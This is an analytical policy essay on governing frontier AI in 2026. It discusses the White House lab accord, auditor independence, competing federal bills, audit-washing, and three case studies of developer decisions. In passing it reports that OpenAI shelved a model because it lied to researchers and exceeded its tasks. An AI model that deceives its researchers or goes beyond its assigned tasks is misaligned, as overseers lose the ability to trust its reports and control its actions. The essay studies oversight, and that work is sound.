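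The accord had no deadlines at first, but its six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed on some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists these deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

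The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. The standards are also internal, so each company can write its own. As Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. A company could meet every date on the list without anyone outside it learning whether its controls work.

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, welcomes the accord but points out that it doesn't define who may audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). An auditor could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to leave the largest risks out of the audit. Desai proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties before the work begins and independent review of the auditors. Schellman sells accredited assurance and would gain from such rules, but some of the same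 demands appeared in the evaluators' open letter in September, which came from organisations that mostly don't compete with Schellman.

Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president presented the accord as a way to work with companies instead of regulating them. The advantages of this approach are that six companies agreed to audits within months, while a federal law might have taken years, and that they can revise their controls as models change. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, is more critical, summarising the terms as an instruction to "police yourselves" while pressing ahead and projecting optimism.

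The government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing leading AI systems, which resulted from an executive order of 2 June. It is harder to judge because the administration has kept it confidential. In a letter to the president, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocates asked him to publish it. It is reasonable to keep a particular model's weaknesses secret, but secrecy about the procedure is harder to defend, because outsiders can't tell what the companies have to show, how long the review takes or what happens if a model does badly.

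### The dispute over federal law

Congress has several proposals for binding rules. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September. Mills reports that it would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year could cost about $91 million. Soares notes that other lawmakers want developers to have a "kill switch", a way to suspend or shut down a model that poses a severe risk.

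Anthropic has been circulating its own bill. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October, and The Next Web described the reaction in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, although Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than legislation already before Congress.

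There is a good case for involving a court. If a judge had reviewed the suspension of Fable 5 in June before it took effect, the judge would have asked what the model could do that its rivals could not. Anthropic's test results showed that rival models could do the same, at least for the exploit in question, so the government would probably have lost. Court review would also make it harder for an administration to punish a company for political reasons in the name of safety.

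The trouble is the standard of proof. In the earlier example, releasing a safe model was worth +1 and releasing a dangerous one −20. If *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, the expected result of releasing it is:

(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 1 − 21*p*

This is negative whenever *p* is above about 5%, so an overseer should then hold the model. If a court would block a model only when danger was more likely than not, every model with a risk between 5% and 50% would go on sale, even though holding it would be better. If the danger also had to be imminent, the court could block even fewer models. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied to researchers and exceeded its tasks, and few judges would call that an imminent catastrophe. If OpenAI had wanted to release the model, the government probably could not have stopped it under Anthropic's draft.

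The developer would also hold most of the evidence the government needed to prove its case. A demanding standard of proof might be tolerable if developers had to hand over full test results, failed versions and records of internal use well before release. Without that duty, the developer would be best able to show that its model was dangerous, but would also have the most to lose by doing so. A better rule might let an agency delay a release for a few weeks if it had a reasonable suspicion and gave its reasons in writing, but require it to convince a court before imposing a longer ban. The delay would give the agency time to test the model, and the court would limit the harm if the agency was wrong.

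Some people also support overriding state law with a single federal standard, which would be simpler because a developer that sells everywhere will soon have to apply different definitions and deadlines to the same incident. But the states currently have the only American laws that require regular reports on these risks. If a federal law ended California's reports on internal deployment and required nothing similar, overseers would lose a source of information that no other regime provides. A federal law might also undo California's registry of auditors, since Anthropic's draft would let evaluators work without a licence. How much would be lost depends on the wording that Anthropic has promised to change.

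### Who has both information and power

Laws in California, New York and Illinois give overseers information about a model but no power over it. Officials can punish a company for a missing or false report, but a developer that honestly discloses a serious danger may still release the model. In the earlier example, a test had no value in this situation unless the developer chose to act on the result.

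The federal government, by contrast, had enough power in June 2026 to take a model away from the public within three days, but no law had required Anthropic to give it the facts it needed. In the example, an overseer without a test did best by holding every model, but no American government is likely to do that. A government is more likely to allow nearly every model and then act abruptly when it receives a report such as Amazon's.

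Only the EU gives the same overseer both detailed information about a model and the power to act on it. Its AI Office can read the unredacted risk assessment, test the model and have it withdrawn. But the Office may not receive the assessment until release day or later, its oversight largely excludes models that never reach the market, and it has not yet used its strongest powers.

Under the White House accord, an independent committee of the company's own board will see the auditor's findings and can presumably press management to delay a release. If its members are willing, they could act faster than any regulator. But they owe duties to a company that earns money from the release, and nobody outside the company has a right to know what they read.

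## When disclosure takes the place of control

Disclosure takes the place of control when publishing information satisfies the demand for oversight but gives nobody the ability to change the outcome. This can happen without dishonesty. A developer may publish a detailed and accurate report on a risky model, and legislators may conclude that somebody is dealing with the problem. The developer is still as free to release the model as before.

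An overseer can check whether disclosure has taken the place of control by imagining that the report had contained the worst plausible finding, and asking what anyone could have done about it. The report was part of a system of control if an agency could have delayed the release, but if outsiders could only have criticised the developer, it mattered only as far as the developer cared about criticism. Even an accurate test had no value in the earlier example, because the developer would have released its model whatever the result.

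Reading a system card does not give anyone control in the sense that Manheim and Homewood quote from management research, which is "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action".

### Four ways it happens

Readers may have no power to act on what they learn. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing without knowing*, a critique of transparency as a way to govern algorithms, explains that most calls for transparency assume that observing a system gives people the knowledge they need to govern it. Ananny and Crawford list ten limits of this reasoning, including that transparency can be disconnected from power. Exposure often works by shaming people, so it fails against anyone who is not vulnerable to shame. It also requires somebody who can understand the information and use it. When bad practices continue after exposure, the public may become more cynical. California's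 reports on internal deployment carry this risk, since the agency that receives them cannot order a developer to change anything.

A developer that chooses what to measure can publish every result and still avoid the most important question. *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, from the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, gives an example from privacy regulation. The Federal Trade Commission's settlements with companies often require an outside assessment of their privacy programmes. These assessments measure a company against its own goals rather than the external standards an audit would use. Google once submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against it several times in the same period, including in cases suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping law. An AI auditor who checks only whether a developer follows its own safety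 policy could miss just as much.

Publishing too much can hide what matters. Some companies do this by accident, and Ananny and Crawford describe how others do it on purpose, for example by answering a request for records with hundreds of reams of paper. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has more than 300 pages. If one page in 300 holds the decisive fact, a reader with time for 30 random pages has a 10% chance of seeing it, or 5% if the developer doubles the length. In practice, readers start with the summary, but the developer writes that too, and this card's summary gave the wrong rating for alignment risk for more than two weeks. AI tools have made long documents much easier to search, as long as the reader knows what to look for.

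An outside review can lend a developer credibility even when the reviewers are not independent or do little work. The German Marshall Fund calls this "audit-washing", after greenwashing. It warns that a poor audit can be worse than useless, because the company may use it to excuse the harm an audit should expose. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) describe AI auditing practice in *AI auditing* as "muddled and imprecise", which makes it easy to call almost any review an audit. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) warn in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that internal audits easily become "safety-washing". They prefer external audits, but only with credible standards, and they do not trust the industry to write those standards itself.

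Manheim and Homewood describe a similar problem in some organisations that have a person approve each automated decision but design the process so that the person cannot really exercise judgement. An outside evaluator who may comment on a release but not delay it is in much the same position. Manheim and Homewood want anyone who supervises an AI system to state their method and explain how it achieves its purpose. A developer that advertised outside oversight would then have to write down what the overseer could stop, which for most voluntary evaluations would be nothing.

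### The charge against AI evaluators

*How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping* argues that outside evaluations of AI models do more harm than good and that funders should consider ending them. The essay is by an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

The essay's first argument responds to Apollo Research's explanation of how its evaluations were supposed to reduce risk. Apollo assumed that regulations would require independent audits and action after a worrying result. The essay argues that no such regulations exist, and that evaluations have drawn money and talent away from the effort to pass them. Its author knew of no outside evaluation that had led anyone to block, postpone or restrict a model.

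The essay also objects that evaluators let development continue until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. It argues that a company that might cause human extinction should first have to show that its research is safe. Evaluators can't provide that assurance, and the UK AI Security Institute acknowledges that it does not aim to designate any system as "safe".

The essay also questions whether evaluators are independent, because developers decide who gets access and on what terms. It quotes an interview in which METR's chief executive declined to describe its work up to then as meaningful oversight. METR had been working under confidentiality agreements and had no formal authority to alert anyone to a problem.

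One reader objected in the comments that laws do exist, including the EU's AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and that evaluators had helped to get them passed. The objection is fair for the EU, where the Commission can act on a test result, but weaker for the American laws, which mostly require more disclosure. The suspension of Fable 5 in June partly contradicts the claim that outside tests never change anything, although the testers worked for Amazon rather than an evaluation organisation.

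The same reader compared the burden of proof for AI with that for medicines. American companies could once sell almost any drug. Regulation then grew in steps, and in 1962, after a public outcry over a disaster, the Food and Drug Administration gained much stronger powers to make manufacturers prove their case before selling a drug. The reader argued that earlier, weaker rules had helped make this possible. Another reader added that a law is easier to pass when organisations that can enforce it already exist, because legislators then only have to make cooperation compulsory.

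One reader who partly agreed with the essay worried that a politician who hears that today's models can't yet cause a catastrophe may stop paying attention and regret it later. But an evaluator that published only alarming results would soon lose the credibility that makes its warnings useful. It could instead publish reassuring results too, and state how long it expects them to hold given how fast models are improving.

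### What disclosure can do without a regulator

People other than regulators can act on what a developer publishes. Investors can withhold money, employees can object or leave, and courts can punish a false statement. Anthropic's current safety policy requires the company to share its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, who can complain if the public version leaves out too much.

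Voluntary disclosure can also help legislators decide what to make compulsory. In its February 2026 announcement of its current kind of safety policy, Anthropic credits earlier policies like its own with informing SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code. It also says that its first policy, in 2023, led it to build better classifiers against chemical and biological misuse, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. Anthropic is judging its own policy, but anyone can check the sequence of events. That sequence suggests that a published commitment can change a company's behaviour even though no outsider can enforce it.

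Disclosure works only if its readers understand the material and are willing to object. *Transparent to whom?* (2018) concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without such a "critical audience". For a system card, the audience might be a few hundred specialists, many of whom work for AI companies or hope to keep their access to those companies.

### Evidence from other fields

Countries with open governments tend to be well governed, but that may be because well-run governments have less to hide. *Testing Transparency* (Daniels, Buntaine and Bangerter, 2020) notes that this correlation had encouraged untested assumptions about openness. In *Does Transparency Improve Governance?*, Fung and Kosack review transparency initiatives around the world and find mixed results. They sort the settings into five "worlds" to explain why similar initiatives succeed in some places and fail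 in others.

Disclosure seems to have worked for facial analysis software. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the error rates of products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The products were wrong for 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women and fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and reported in 2019 that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points at all three companies. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group.

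The comparison group had only two companies. The three named companies also knew what kind of test to expect, so they may have improved more on the test than in ordinary use. But naming them probably made a difference. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, considers such audits pivotal in spurring advocacy about the harms of AI.

Facebook's civil rights audit had much less effect, according to the German Marshall Fund. The company, now called Meta, commissioned it in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups. In the 89-page final report, published in July 2020, the auditors called Facebook's decision to leave up certain posts by President Trump one of several "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not all. Rashad Robinson, who led the advocacy group Color of Change, called the audit "a road map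 without a vehicle". In autumn 2021, the whistleblower Frances Haugen's revelations drew attention to the same failings again. One of the auditors, Laura Murphy, later defended the audit and pointed to tangible results.

Facebook's auditors were as candid as the facial analysis researchers, so candour can't explain the difference. The researchers chose their own test and could repeat it without anyone's permission. They produced one figure per company, which customers could compare and engineers could improve without harming the business. Facebook's audit had no benchmark for success, and its proposals affected decisions about political speech that management wanted to keep for itself.

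A developer's figures on jailbreak resistance share some of the features that helped with facial analysis. Outsiders can attack a public model, and business customers have a reason to prefer a safer product. Disclosure about internal deployment has almost none of these features. No customer can switch to a rival, outsiders can't repeat the measurement, and limiting internal use would slow the company's own research. Public pressure is therefore likely to work least well on internal deployment, where overseers also have the least access.

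Research on audits in other industries suggests what could replace that pressure. Farley and Lansang (2025) conclude from the history of financial auditing that governments should require AI audits, carried out by professional auditors against set standards and under government supervision. Raji, Xu and colleagues find in *Outsider Oversight* that AI policy has neglected another lesson from older fields, the need to enable third parties to take part effectively.

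### Three decisions in 2026

Three decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI show how much influence outsiders had in practice.

| | Anthropic drops its pause commitments (February) | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Anthropic declares a threshold met (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knew beforehand | Anthropic | OpenAI; unclear who else | Anthropic; METR had seen much of the evidence |
| Who decided | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
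| How the public learned | Announcement and new policy | Newspaper report, then confirmation | Stock market filing |
| Could an outsider have changed the result? | Only by persuasion | Probably not before a release | Only by persuasion |

#### The pause commitments

From 2023, Anthropic's safety policy required certain safeguards before the company could train or release more capable models. This amounted to a promise to stop if the safeguards were not ready, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not commit to following if other companies do not. It also replaced some hard commitments with goals that Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and the company promised to grade its progress towards them in public.

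Anthropic gave several reasons. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold, but results were often ambiguous. In biology, for example, its models passed most quick tests, so Anthropic could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the strongest protections seemed impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable attackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

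The current version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), adds the argument that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a real difficulty, but it was just as foreseeable in 2023. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

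Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of disclosure replacing control. Outsiders now get regular risk reports and a published list of safety goals, but they no longer have a commitment that Anthropic will act on what the reports might reveal. That commitment was never enforceable, however. Anthropic's management proposes changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published safety framework, but Anthropic meets that requirement with a separate document, so it could probably weaken the voluntary policy without breaking the law.

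Anthropic itself writes that the best solution would probably be for third parties to decide whether each developer's safety argument is adequate. If that arrangement had existed in February, Anthropic would have needed to convince those third parties as well as its own board.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had both the evidence and the power to act on it. It gave up GPT-6.1 Astra even though, according to Gangwar, the model seemed likely to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

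Here OpenAI exercised control without publishing anything first, which is the reverse of the usual worry. According to Ray, it confirmed the decision on 28 September, hours after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it. OpenAI might have announced the decision anyway, but nobody outside the company could be sure it would.

The decision was cautious, but without knowing which standard the model failed, an overseer could not tell whether other companies' models would pass, or whether GPT-6.2 Astra, released seven weeks later, met the same standard or a revised one. Cancelling a release alone also does not stop employees from using the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that development should be safe inside the company too. Outsiders would need usage records to check whether it is.

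If OpenAI had decided to go ahead in October, an outsider probably could not have stopped it in time. The European Commission could have acted once the model was on the market. The US government might have tried an order like the one in June, but only if somebody had told it about the test results. The public reaction to the Hugging Face attack two months earlier may have influenced OpenAI, which would count in favour of disclosure, but nothing OpenAI has published settles whether it did.

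#### The acceleration threshold

The relevant threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is a doubling of the pace of progress, with AI as a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods would each normally triple in a year, so their combined effect would grow by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the pace, it would grow by a factor of 9² = 81. METR's reports of 5 November did not settle whether Anthropic had reached this threshold.

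*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it added a new determination, which it based on the company's overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It also removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

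Relying on forecasts makes sense for an early warning, because benchmarks reveal faster research only after it is done. But outsiders can't judge a forecast they haven't seen. The filing does not identify the future models or state how much acceleration Anthropic expects, or when. Anthropic had also redacted the forecasts from METR's assessment.

Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so a document written for investors gave the public this information before the next risk report did. This supports the argument that disclosure to investors is useful. But investors may not want the same response as a safety regulator. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the original filing as putting AI that improves AI at the core of the business plan. An investor who agrees could take the news as a reason to buy shares.

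Anthropic's immediate response was to evaluate the implications and promise further reports. Once the threshold is met, its policy calls for comprehensive records of AI development, which AI systems would search for misconduct by staff or models. The policy also calls for ambitious security research and systematic tests of how its models behave. These plans are substantial, but Anthropic commits to delaying development as needed only if it has, or will soon have, a model above the threshold and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

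The policy's promise of outside review may not apply either. Anthropic guarantees a review when a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a model that crosses the threshold. But in its system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic states that this model has not crossed the threshold, though the company is uncertain. Zinner notes that this statement and Anthropic's declaration that the threshold has been met can both be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns expected progress. Read literally, though, the policy would let Anthropic publish its next risk report without a review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could close this gap by requesting one.

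Even a prompt review might not produce published findings until late March 2027, more than four months after the determination. Anthropic published its last risk report on 14 August and allows up to six months between reports, so the next could appear in mid-February. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment. They could embarrass the company but not overrule it. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic's founders will largely run the company through a special share, and that the founders and employees together can overrule even the Trust.

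### Amodei's case for binding tests

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had already accepted that publishing information was no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he argued that transparency had been the right policy while nobody knew what form the risks would take. Detailed rules written in 2023 or 2024 might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real dangers, while disclosure would supply the evidence for precise rules later, which was why Anthropic had supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei thought Mythos Preview had ended this period of uncertainty, because its hacking abilities showed that AI models now mattered to national security.

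Amodei proposed treating the most capable models like aircraft, which need approval from the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests found unacceptable risks. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei also wanted safeguards against political favouritism, and thought stricter measures might be necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

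This would address the competition problem Anthropic cited as a reason for dropping its pause commitments, because the same rules would bind its rivals. It would also have given GPT-6.1 Astra's test results to an outsider with the power to act, whatever OpenAI decided. But the draft bill Anthropic was circulating by October was considerably weaker, because it required proof in court of an imminent risk.

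Amodei's proposal is also less suited to automated research than to the other risks. A faulty aircraft is dangerous mainly once it carries passengers, but a model that accelerates AI research does so inside the company, before release. His essay describes a government power over deployment and release but does not make clear whether that includes internal use. If it does not, the government could keep such a model off the market while the company kept using it to build the next one.
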